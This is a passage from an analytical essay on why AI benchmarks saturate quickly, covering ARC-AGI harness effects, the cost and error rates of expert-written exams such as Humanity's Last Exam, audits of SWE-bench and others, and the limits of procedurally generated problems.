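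With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. Many of its failures on the Standard harness therefore probably came from losing track of what it had already learned, not from failing to understand the games. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had reported a similar finding for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

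| Version | Release | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, grid puzzles | 2019 | Little progress until late 2024 | 98.5% for several models in 2026 |
| 2, harder grid puzzles | March 2025 | 0.0–1.3% | 54% in the 2025 results, 89.2% in June 2026, 95.8% in November 2026 |
| 3, games | March 2026 | 0.37% (0.50% after rescoring) | 30.16% in July, 62.7% (Standard) and 99.9% (Provider Adapter) in September |

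By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on version 3, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. The table doesn't give the harness for each score. GPT-6's 99.95% is from its Provider Adapter run, so the other scores near 100% may not be Standard results either. With the Provider Adapter, at least, version 3 lasted a little over five months before a model scored close to 100%.

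### Worn out for some models only

The same results page shows that version 3 is still a useful test for other models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, both released in the autumn of 2026, each scored 96.5% on version 1. On version 2 they scored 83.9% and 81.7%. On version 3 Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Someone choosing between these two models would learn far more from the games in version 3 than from the grid puzzles in versions 1 and 2.

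Version 3 is too hard for many smaller models. Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17%, Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42% and Claude Haiku 5.5 2.82%. They scored between 57% and 62% on version 2, in the range where a test can be most informative. As the item response curve predicts, an item that is no longer informative for one group of models can still be useful for another. Most of the worry about running out of problems concerns frontier models, and a tester who works with small models can still use tests that have become too easy for frontier ones.

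Some of the gap on version 3 may come from the harness. Astra at low reasoning effort scored 17.5% on the Standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. If ARC Prize tested small models on the Standard harness and the leading models with adapters, the published scores exaggerate the difference in ability.

### Practice with the form, or better reasoning?

Models may have improved rapidly on version 3 because developers trained them on similar games, or because the models became better at learning unfamiliar things in general. In the first case, the models have learned a particular form of problem, and a designer could make them fail again by changing it. In the second, a new form would defeat them only briefly. Version 3 is no longer a useful test of the best models either way, but only the second explanation threatens the supply of new forms. Evidence that developers train on published forms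 is therefore partly good news for people who invent problems.

Many people have worked on the ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize knew of at least eight efforts in 2024 to solve version 1 by organisations with more than $1 million in funding. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC-AGI scores when releasing models, so they have a commercial reason to do well.

Cognizant has shown most clearly that practice with a form of problem can replace general ability. Its researchers trained a model with only 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on nothing but ARC data. The model solved about 76% of version 1's public evaluation tasks after a little over four hours of training and testing on one chip. The same approach solved only about 17% of version 2, a fairly modest redesign that keeps the grids and colours but changes the tasks.

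The evidence on frontier models is less clear. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Kamradt replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning, since a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. Two games are too few to show which explanation is right.

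A ready-made method for one game can also be useless in another. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 used a harness hand-built for one ARC-AGI-3 game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But methods are easy to pass on once somebody has written them down. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Google's small Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the 25 public games with the help of manuals written by GPT-5.6. This is a software company's account of its own product, but it shows that a game has little novelty left once a good description of it exists.

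Astra's results are the best evidence for a general improvement. ARC Prize took its headline scores from unpublished games, so Astra could not look up their solutions. The model took notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were and the order of actions needed. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote programs that solved mazes and predicted how patrols would move. Training on similar games could have taught it some of these habits. Still, a model that builds a working description of each new game has learned something more general than the rules of a few games, and changing the rules again may not be enough to make it fail.

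### Fewer gaps and bigger tests

If people's abilities stay roughly constant and models don't lose skills, the set of tasks that people can do and models can't must shrink. This follows almost by logic alone, but it doesn't establish how large the set still is. Version 3 shows that a gap can close where experts expected it to last. Before the launch, ARC Prize had guessed that models would need many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

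Designers who make problems harder can also make them too hard for people. After testing tasks for version 2, ARC Prize had a set that fewer than two people had solved, and it half-jokingly suggested calling them "ARC-AGI-2 Extreme". Such a test might challenge models for longer, but its problems would no longer be easy for people, and designers would need other evidence that each task was sound.

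The claim that designers search close to past failures fits version 2, which kept the old format and targeted weaknesses its designers had observed. It fits version 3 less well, because moving from puzzles to games was a large change. Nobody has shown that designers in general search this way, so the claim is a conjecture based on one team's habits.

The evidence is firmer that each ARC-AGI test has been more elaborate than the last. People needed about 2.3 minutes for a version 2 task. The version 3 study had about 500 participants, who tried about nine games per 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. ARC Prize paid them $115 a session plus $5 for each game they completed. The project needed a team of game designers, and ARC Prize announced five AI labs as sponsors of its development. Testing a model is also expensive. Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000.

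The timing may be a bigger problem than the money. An early version of the games was on show in the summer of 2025, more than six months before the launch, so version 3 took longer to develop than Astra took to master it. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with ARC Prize's Mike Knoop, the foundation planned a new version every year up to version 5. In September ARC Prize was still exploring what the next generation should measure, including open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. In late November its results page had scores for only three versions. If tests come out yearly and last five months, there will be no working ARC-AGI test for the best models for seven months of each year.

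That is an extrapolation from one short-lived test, and three lifetimes from a single series (about five years, 15 months and five months) don't establish a general rule. A slower year for AI progress, or a better idea for a test, could reverse the trend. But the three versions show that a new form of test no longer guarantees a long period of use.

### Changing the recipe

ARC-AGI's designers have always wanted problems that ordinary people can solve quickly and a program can grade. In a May 2026 essay, Epoch AI attributes the shortage of new test problems to constraints like these. It advises people who write problems to drop at least one of the four traditional requirements: that the problems use only text, that an expert can finish them within hours, that they are easy to grade, and that experts do better on them than AI.

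The easiest way to make such problems is to stop limiting them to text. At a staff gathering, Epoch AI's team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them and gave AI systems the instruction manual. The systems had to identify the step in which each part was first used, and top models scored around 40%. The team had no rigorous human baseline, but informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. The essay suggests that one person can still make an interesting test of this kind in a week. The furniture test is a good counterexample to the claim that every new form of problem needs a more elaborate setup, since its materials were easy to get and its answers are easy to mark.

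It is less clear how long such tests will last. According to the essay, visual reasoning is weaker than reasoning about text but improving rapidly, and ARC-AGI arguably belongs in this category. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison isn't quite fair to Epoch AI, because models receive the ARC-AGI-3 games as a text description of each frame and don't have to interpret images. The furniture test does require interpreting images, and Kelly and colleagues also found that most of the remaining errors on tasks people find easy were in visual perception.

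Longer tasks are another option, though just adding text may not keep tests difficult for long. Older tests filled a model's working memory with data, much of it artificial, and required the model to keep track of it. Claude Mythos scored 80% on one of these, where earlier models had scored below 40%. Epoch AI is more hopeful about long runs of strategy games such as *Magic: The Gathering*, in which a player should improve with experience, and big software projects such as writing a compiler that matches the ones people use. Such tests take more time and computing to run, and comparing models with humans means paying skilled people to work for just as long. Epoch AI concedes that some of the hardest programming projects may already be within models' reach.

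If the answers don't have to be easy to grade, testers can use almost any task that people do for a living as a test, but they then need judges. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' work, and Epoch AI recommends borrowing other systems of human judgement. For example, an AI system might compete for a best-paper award or submit an article to a law review. The results would be messier, slower to obtain, and harder to compare from one occasion to the next.

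The last ingredient is that experts can do better than the models. If writers drop this requirement, they can set unsolved research problems whose solutions a program can check, or optimisation tasks with no fixed ceiling. PostTrainBench, for example, measures how well an AI system can improve another model through further training. Testers can keep using such a task after AI has overtaken people, because there may always be a better solution. However, they can no longer rely on human success to show that a problem is solvable, and the percentage of correct answers may not mean much.

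Epoch AI makes a convincing case that people can still find things that models do badly. But pictures and longer tasks only work as tests while people handle them better than models, and that gap will also close if models keep improving. Human judging and open-ended problems don't depend on the gap, so they are the stronger answer to the argument that the supply must run out. Oddly shaped puzzles were attractive because anyone could see they were fair and a program could mark them quickly, and these alternatives lose much of that advantage.

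### Do odd failures matter?

Some of the simplest problems that models fail are trick questions. Epoch AI's essay reports that some models advise a car owner to walk to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one question from GSM8K, but people get that question wrong too. The essay compares these mistakes to the cognitive biases that lead people to answer without thinking carefully enough.

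SimpleBench is a systematic attempt to measure something like this. According to the same essay, models' scores had climbed for a year and a half and were close to the human average by May 2026. Short written questions about everyday sense may therefore be unlikely to reveal a lasting gap between models and people. The essay's author also doubts that the remaining mistakes matter much in practice, because a model doing a larger task will probably notice and correct them. That is a guess, which could be tested by planting such traps in realistic tasks and counting how often the model recovers. Even so, one trick question that a model reliably fails is enough to refute a claim that it never makes elementary mistakes.

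WeirdML is a more practical test in which a language model has to write a program that learns from an unusual dataset. *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark* describes tasks such as recognising a shape from 512 scattered points, many of them noise, or predicting who won a beginners' chess game from a list of moves. The model gets five submissions and sees its accuracy after each one. The test was a side project that took the equivalent of two to four weeks of full-time work and probably less than $200 in model usage fees.

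Its first results date from the time of OpenAI's o1-preview, so they show what the test could measure, not how well current models do. When the shapes always had the same position and size, o1-preview averaged 98%. When they could be anywhere, at any angle and size, the best runs of any model scored only a little above 60%. In the hardest task, a program had to reassemble an image from nine shuffled pieces, and no model did significantly better than chance. None of the models used the correct positions, which were in the training data, to rebuild the original images, alter them and cut them up again to get many more examples. A failure like this matters more than a mistake about a car wash, because a machine-learning engineer might need that technique at work.

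However, WeirdML had no human scores, because its author expected each task to take a person several hours. Without human scores, it is hard to know the highest possible score, and the author was unsure what it was for the image task. A test that one person can make in a month may be odd and relevant, but proving it is fair can take far more work than inventing it.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that its games isolate the novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation that real tasks also demand. If so, failures in the games should predict failures on real tasks. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that François Chollet, who created the series, told an interviewer at the launch that a rapid rise in scores would mean real progress towards AGI. When the rise came, ARC Prize called it meaningful progress but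 declined to call Astra an AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world.

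## What does one valid hard problem cost, and why are so many faulty?

Many benchmarks rely on very difficult questions that experts write in an ordinary form, rather than on a new form of problem. Humanity's Last Exam is one of them, and its organisers published enough detail to follow a question from first draft to finished exam.

One of the exam's questions is how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail. The answer is a single number, so a program can mark it easily. But if the question's writer got the number wrong, most readers couldn't tell.

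### From draft to exam

The writer had to supply the question, its answer and a detailed explanation of the answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* required the question to be original and precise, with an answer that experts would accept and that nobody could find with a quick web search. A question without an image, like this one, then went to six current models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and GPT-4o compared each reply with the writer's answer. One match was enough to reject the question, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if only one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

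The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions stumped the models and went on to human reviewers, and 2,500 are in the public exam, about one for every 28 logged attempts. This ratio overstates how often questions were rejected, because a writer could try several versions of the same question and the organisers kept some questions for a private set.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields and gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help the writer improve it. In a second round, organisers and trained reviewers approved the best questions. But reviewers didn't have to check the whole solution if that would take more than five minutes. That is enough time to see that the hummingbird question is clear, but probably not to find an anatomical study and confirm the number of tendons. Many questions therefore probably entered the exam without a second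 person solving them.

The organisers' limit is understandable given the number of questions. Spending five minutes on each of 13,000 questions takes about 1,100 hours, and solving them all once would take 26,000 hours if an independent solution took two hours on average. Instead of having every question solved, the organisers had experts examine samples of 200 questions and students at leading American universities fully solve a sample. After the release, they offered rewards for reports of serious errors.

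The exam's first results cover eight models, with no published human baseline for comparison. A baseline would be hard to arrange because the exam spans more than a hundred subjects, and each part would need its own specialists. An expert on bird anatomy probably couldn't answer the question about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics.

### What the work costs

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, which is far below the real cost because it excludes the reviewers, the organisers, the fees for running the models and most of the writers' time. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and at least 1,950 of the public questions won no money, though anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

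Rejected work can easily cost more than the prizes. Suppose each of the 70,000 attempts took half an hour, and the writers' time cost $100 an hour. The attempts would have taken 35,000 hours, or 14 hours for every public question, so each question would have cost $1,400 before anyone reviewed it. Both assumptions are invented, but they show how a low yield multiplies the cost of writing.

GPQA, an earlier set of graduate-level science questions, reportedly cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. Tests with long tasks can cost far more, even before anyone writes a task. METR, a research organisation, rates AI models by how long skilled people need for the tasks the models can complete, so it needs human times to compare them with. Two human baselines for each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take

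2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialist work. At $300 an hour, that would cost $960,000. If a third of the attempts failed and somebody had to repeat them, the total would rise to 4,800 hours.

### Why more money doesn't solve the timing problem

A bigger budget lets organisers hire more people at once, but some steps have to wait for others. In the first audit of Humanity's Last Exam, experts looked for common kinds of imprecise question. The organisers then had to remove or revise similar questions throughout the exam before they could audit a new sample. A 32-hour task takes one person at least four working days, whatever the budget. Ten specialists working full time would need eight weeks for the 3,200 hours, assuming ten suitable people were free. Esposito and Zhang add that experts need years of professional practice before they can write the hardest items, so the supply of writers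 can't grow quickly either.

Models keep improving while an item is being written and reviewed. On the item response curve used earlier, an item with slope 2 stays usable until the best model's ability exceeds its difficulty by about 1.1 units. Suppose a writer matches the difficulty to today's best model and the frontier gains 2.2 units a year. The item will be usable for six months after drafting, so if review takes six months, it will be too easy by the time the benchmark comes out. An item that the best model solves only 10% of the time at drafting will stay usable for a full year.

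Writers therefore have a good reason to make questions much harder than current models can answer. But if every model fails a question, they can't tell whether it is slightly too hard or far too hard. Humanity's Last Exam also shows how soon models can improve. On its text questions, o1, which was part of the trial, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which wasn't, already scored 13.4% in the paper that introduced the exam.

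### Must difficulty cost more and more?

In Esposito and Zhang's formula, an item is most valuable when its difficulty θ matches the capability *c* of frontier models, and it loses value as its exposure grows. To this they add a cost, *C*(θ), which is the least anyone can pay for an item of difficulty θ. They make two assumptions about it:

*C*′(θ) > 0 and *C*″(θ) > 0

The first means that harder items cost more, and the second that each extra step in difficulty costs more than the one before. For example, if the cost tripled with every unit of difficulty, items at levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 might cost $100, $300, $900 and $2,700. A useful item needs a difficulty close to *c*, so replacing a worn-out item costs about *C*(*c*), which rises ever more steeply as models improve.

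The conclusion follows only because Esposito and Zhang built it into their assumptions. They didn't estimate the cost curve from the prices of real test items. Their assumption about an item's value is close to what the item response curve implies, but the shape of the cost curve is much less certain. Even if they assumed the right shape, costs won't necessarily rise faster each year, because that also depends on how fast models improve and whether writers get better tools.

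Esposito and Zhang also assume that an item's difficulty depends on the quality of the expert who writes it. This is plausible for graduate-level science questions, but less so for ARC-AGI-3 and Epoch AI's furniture test, neither of which required specialist knowledge. Writing such tests still takes skill, but not necessarily rare professional expertise, so their argument is stronger for expert exams than for test problems in general.

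Esposito and Zhang also conclude that private organisations will spend too little on benchmarks, because a producer pays the whole cost but receives only a fraction of the benefit to society. If that fraction is a quarter, the producer stops spending when the last dollar brings $4 of public benefit, although society would gain from further spending until the last dollar brought only $1. This result too follows from an assumption, but a reasonable one, since anybody can use a public benchmark without paying for it. They acknowledge that nobody knows how large the fraction is.

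### The pay data and where they come from

Esposito and Zhang use data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI models, as evidence that hard items need scarce labour. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour on micro1's tasks than in their main jobs. The premium was 35% to 50% for people in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarce credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. Adjusted for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest quarter.

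If the figures are right, companies pay more for difficult evaluation work. But the figures are wages for a range of tasks, not prices of finished benchmark items, and they don't show how those prices changed as models improved. A 50% premium on hourly pay is also modest. By comparison, if the share of usable drafts fell from one in five to one in twenty, each item would need four times as much writing. So if items are becoming much more expensive, rejected drafts and checking may be a bigger cause than hourly pay.

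Esposito and Zhang say the higher pay reflects scarce judgment and not just longer tasks, because the premium remained large after they adjusted for completion time. But this result is harder to interpret because they had already used completion time, along with difficulty ratings and the spread of quality scores, to decide which tasks were difficult. They cite an unpublished manuscript for the dataset, so readers have little to check the figures against.

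There is also a conflict of interest. Micro1's page for Esposito and Zhang's paper lists Mark Esposito as the company's chief economist and Liu Zhang as a member of Harvard University. Tech Policy Press' biographical page, *Mark Esposito*, also lists him as micro1's chief economist. The text of the working paper describes micro1 as a talent platform but doesn't mention his position there.

The two economists had earlier written a related paper, *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), with micro1's founder and chief executive, Ali Ansari. *No Last Mile* models an economy in which people do evaluation and similar work to keep AI useful as tasks and standards change. They conclude that this work will always need some share of the workforce, and suggest 5% to 7% in the long run. The result depends on assuming that AI capability loses value over time. Without that loss, the share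 in their formula is zero. They also assume that only human labour can make up the loss, so the model can't show whether AI might eventually do the work instead.

micro1 sells this kind of labour and benefits if customers believe it will stay scarce and necessary. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the reasoning about public benchmarks doesn't depend on micro1's data at all. But the claim that hard items get ever more expensive needs evidence from someone without a stake in the answer.

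### Choosing hard questions also selects faulty ones

The trial against models can let faulty questions through, however well the writers are paid. A question passes if no model gives the writer's answer, which happens easily when that answer is wrong. Suppose the hummingbird bone supported three pairs of tendons but the writer had entered four. A model that correctly answered "three" would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass.

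Even a small share of faulty questions can become a large share of the ones that models fail. Let *f* be the share of faulty items and *p* the share of sound items that a model solves. If the model always gets faulty items wrong, their share of its failures is

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*))

Take a test with 1,000 items, of which 50, or 5%, are faulty.

| Sound items solved | Failures on sound items | Failures on faulty items | Faulty share of all failures |
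|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | 9.5 on average | 50 | 84% |

As a model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, but the number of faulty items stays the same. On this test, even a perfect model would score 95%, and a model that scored 94% would have solved about 99% of the sound items. Anyone studying that model's failures to learn what AI still can't do would mostly find mistakes made by the item writers.

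The same thing happens when organisers first select the questions. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 5% of the 70,000 attempts for Humanity's Last Exam had contained a fault that made every model fail. Those 3,500 attempts would have made up 27% of the 13,000 that reached reviewers. Attempts aren't all different questions, but the calculation shows why a low error rate among drafts doesn't guarantee a low error rate among the questions that pass. Reviewers then have to find those errors in the questions that are hardest to check.

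In real tests, a faulty problem doesn't always lower a model's score. The model may give the same wrong answer as the answer key, either because it makes the writer's mistake or because that answer was in its training data. Other faults don't affect the score, such as a poor written explanation of a correct answer.

### What the audits found

This selection effect occurred in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Automatic tests decide whether a model's code has solved each task. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

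The 59% applies only to the audited tasks, and the auditors concentrated on those where they expected to find faults. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the error rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%, though it could be higher. The difference between the two rates is roughly what we would expect from the formula, because faulty tasks accumulate among the ones models fail.

Percentages from other audits also count different things.

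| Benchmark | What the checkers examined | Result | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them | At least 59.4% | Tasks with tests that reject correct solutions |
| SWE-bench Pro | Public tasks | About 30% | Faulty tasks, by OpenAI's estimate |
| FrontierMath | The whole collection | 42% | Problems with errors that Epoch AI's update addressed |
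| Humanity's Last Exam, organisers' audit | A sample of 200 questions | 15.4% | Questions on which experts still disagreed with the stored answer |
| Humanity's Last Exam, organisers' second check | Biology, chemistry and health questions | About 18% | The same kind of disagreement |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Alibaba's check | All 2,500 questions | 45.7% revised, 27.6% uncertain | Questions with any correction, and questions nobody could settle |

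SWE-bench Pro is a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's 30% estimate covers SWE-bench Pro's public tasks in general, so it isn't directly comparable with the 59.4%, which covers only tasks that models failed. The 42% for FrontierMath isn't necessarily the share of problems with wrong answers. The table can't show which benchmark is the most reliable, but it shows that all of them were released with serious errors, even though experts had reviewed at least some of the benchmarks beforehand.

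The two sets of results for Humanity's Last Exam are far apart, mainly because the checkers used different standards. The organisers used several reviewers and let the question's writer reply to objections. In the biology, chemistry and health check, the disagreement rate rose from 18% to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. The organisers say that sometimes only one reviewer found the decades-old paper that confirmed an answer. So a dispute isn't proof of an error, and someone who uses only one checker per question may discard good questions.

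Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) conducted the Alibaba check, reported in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several frontier models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions without changes. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and an in-house expert settled on a final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 whose correctness nobody could establish.

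The last two numbers add up to 73% of the exam, but not all of those questions are faulty. Some of the 1,143 needed only a better explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many had more serious problems. After the revision, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points on the full set of text questions and 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up 9.95 / 38.04, or about 26%, of the set. Results for the other models give between 24% and 29%.

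That is still well above the organisers' 15.4%. With a sample of 200, chance alone would normally keep that estimate between about 10% and 20%, so different standards probably contribute to the gap too. For example, one revised question concerns a way of speeding up language models in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because the hardware performs the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who had measured the rate might defend the original answer, and the wording should have made clear whether the theoretical or the measured rate was meant.

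Other errors are less debatable. One chemistry question had wrong molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy all its conditions.

The revision raised every model's score by roughly 8 to 12 points but hardly changed their order. Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, Claude Opus 4.6 second and GPT-5.2 third, though the gap between first and third shrank from 7.1 to 4.9 points. Errors in the problems therefore matter less for comparing these models than for measuring how much of the subject they have mastered.

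### Can models do the checking?

If models now help to find errors, valid items may become cheaper to produce. Epoch AI's benchmarking team is interested in how AI can speed up benchmark development more generally, and the Epoch AI podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses this.

The table of 1,000 items also shows how much checking a strong model could save. Checkers looking for the 50 faulty items can start with those where the model disagrees with the stored answer. If the model solves half the sound items, they have to examine 525 items, or about ten for each faulty one. If it solves 90%, they examine 145, or about three for each faulty one. At 99%, they examine about 60, most of which are faulty.

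This help is greatest when the test is nearly obsolete because models already solve most of its sound questions. If the best model solves only 10% of the sound questions on a new exam, checkers would still have to examine 905 of the 1,000 questions to find the same 50 faults. Today's models may therefore be very useful for cleaning up old benchmarks but much less useful for validating the hardest new ones, where experts' time is most expensive.

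Checkers can learn more from models by comparing answers from several of them. If different models repeatedly give the same answer and it isn't the stored one, the stored answer is worth rechecking. A person still has to decide which answer is right, because models can share a mistake, as with the trick question about walking to the car wash. If organisers removed every question on which the models agreed with one another but not with the writer, they would lose some of the best evidence of shared weaknesses.

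Zhai and colleagues left that decision to experts, but their use of models makes the score gains harder to interpret. Disagreement between models and the stored answer helped to pick the questions for closer inspection, so scores on those questions were likely to rise once the answers were changed. Some of the rise could come from experts accepting a mistake the models shared. The 30- to 40-point gains on changed questions are good evidence that many of the original answers penalised models unfairly, but they aren't an independent test of the corrections.

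They also report a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the questions or answers. After the revision, the models' stated confidence matched their results better. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions. This is limited as independent evidence for the revision, because when checkers mark many more of a confident model's answers as correct, the mismatch shrinks even though the model hasn't changed.

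This kind of checking can't yet settle every question. It left 689 uncertain, some because they needed outside references or rarer expertise, and others because the experts couldn't agree. Among the questions that failed the first check, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities were uncertain, while most in mathematics were clearly right or wrong. Models can reduce the cost of finding a wrong calculation, but they help much less when there is no agreed way to settle the answer, or when the evidence is an experiment that only the question's writer has done.

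## Can a program generate test problems without end?

An expert may need hours to write and check one hard question, while a program can produce thousands of problems with their answers in seconds. AI researchers call this procedural generation. Educational testers have worked on the same idea since the late 1960s, under the name automatic item generation. Usually, an expert writes a question template with gaps and a list of permitted values, and a computer fills the gaps. Exam boards mainly want many versions of equal difficulty, so that candidates who sit an exam early can't pass the answers to those who sit it later. AI testers want fresh versions too, but they also need problems that stay hard as models improve.

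### Three ways to generate a problem

The simplest method is to fill a template with random values. Hong, Wu and colleagues use it for RV-Bench, the benchmark they present in *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*. Each template is a short piece of code that draws the random values, computes the answer and writes out the question. One of the original problems has a right triangle with short sides of 10 and 24, and a line from the right-angled corner to the midpoint of the longest side. It asks for the cosine of the angle between that line and the side of length 10. The answer is the length of that side divided by the length of the longest side, which is 10/26, or about 0.38. The program draws two new lengths between 5 and 30 and repeats the calculation. If 16 replaces the 10 and 10 replaces the 24, the answer is about 0.85. A person therefore has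 to solve the problem only once, in general form, and the program can then solve every version.

A program can also build a problem from a system of rules and use a solver to find the answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* does this with logic formulas. The program picks an operator such as "and" or "implies", puts either another operator or a simple statement on each side of it, and continues to a chosen depth. It can then evaluate the formula from the innermost parts outwards. This varies the structure of the problem as well as its numbers. For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues wrote 40 generators in six areas of mathematics, each with a suitable solver. For some counting problems the program lists every case, and for one type of geometry problem it draws the figure and counts the shapes with image-recognition software.

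The third method is to plant a solution, which means choosing the answer first and building the problem around it. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, generate Rubik's Cube problems from random turns. If the program starts with a solved cube, it can restore it by undoing the turns in reverse order, so it has an answer without knowing how to solve a cube. A checker accepts any other series of legal turns that also works. Planting is useful whenever an answer is much easier to check than to find. If the problem should have only one answer, the program also has to rule out others. A Sudoku generator can start from a completed grid and hide some of the digits, but if it hides too many, several grids will fit. (Language models can write problems too, but then nothing guarantees the answer.)

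### Twenty-five billion puzzles and one method

In a well-known type of logic puzzle, five houses stand in a row. Each has a colour, an owner's nationality, a drink, a pet and a hobby. The solver has to work out which belongs where from clues such as "the tea drinker lives next to the red house". The five colours can go in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, and so can the values of each of the other attributes. That makes

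120⁵ = 24,883,200,000

arrangements. A program can pick one at random, list true clues about it, and then remove clues one by one for as long as a solver confirms that only one arrangement fits.

The same method solves all these puzzles. The solver lists the houses where each value, such as a colour or a drink, could go and crosses out those that a clue excludes. If it gets stuck, it tries one of the remaining possibilities and goes back if that leads to a contradiction. Renaming the values can turn any arrangement into any other, so the puzzles differ mainly in their clues, which the program also draws from a short list of types.

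Information theory gives a general form of this point. Let *K*(*x*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints an item *x*. If a generator *G* prints *x* when it starts from a random seed *s*, then

*K*(*x*) ≤ |*G*| + |*s*| + *k*

where |*G*| and |*s*| are the lengths of the generator and the seed, and *k* is a small constant for the instruction to run one on the other. The inequality holds because the generator and its seed together are already a program that prints *x*. Choosing one arrangement of the houses takes 35 random bits, since 2³⁵ is about 34 billion, and choosing the clues takes some more. If the generator is ten kilobytes long, or 80,000 bits, nearly all of each puzzle's description is the part that it shares with every other puzzle.

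A longer seed gives more instances, but random bits almost never encode a new idea. A new kind of puzzle has to come from the generator, which a person wrote. The program can therefore produce endless new instances, but not endless new families of problems.

The last step is informal, because the inequality concerns only the length of a problem's description, not its difficulty. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, takes one line to state, and mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 250 years. A few lines of code could print every statement of arithmetic in order of length, and no single method can settle all of them. In that sense a short program can produce endless families. But it can't supply the answers, and nearly all the statements would be trivial or uninteresting.

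The need to supply correct answers limits most generators more than the length of their code does. If a generator uses a fast solver to find its answers, a model that learns the solver's method can in effect solve every problem the generator will ever produce. A generator can avoid this by planting the solution, which means choosing the answer first and building the problem from it. For example, it can multiply two 300-digit primes and give a model the product to factor, and nobody has published a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. But a problem that every model fails can't distinguish one model from another, and with shorter primes, the result depends largely on how much computing the model may use.

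### Settings for difficulty

Most generators have settings meant to make their problems harder, such as a puzzle's size, the depth of reasoning it requires, or the number of distractors (irrelevant statements mixed in with the relevant ones). *OMEGA* has a separate measure of complexity for each template, such as the number of letters in a counting problem or the number of digits in the answer.

Raising these settings doesn't always make a problem harder. Utsho and colleagues control the difficulty of the Rubik's Cube by the number of random turns, but any position can be solved in at most 20 moves, so a scramble of 100 turns is about as hard as one of 30.

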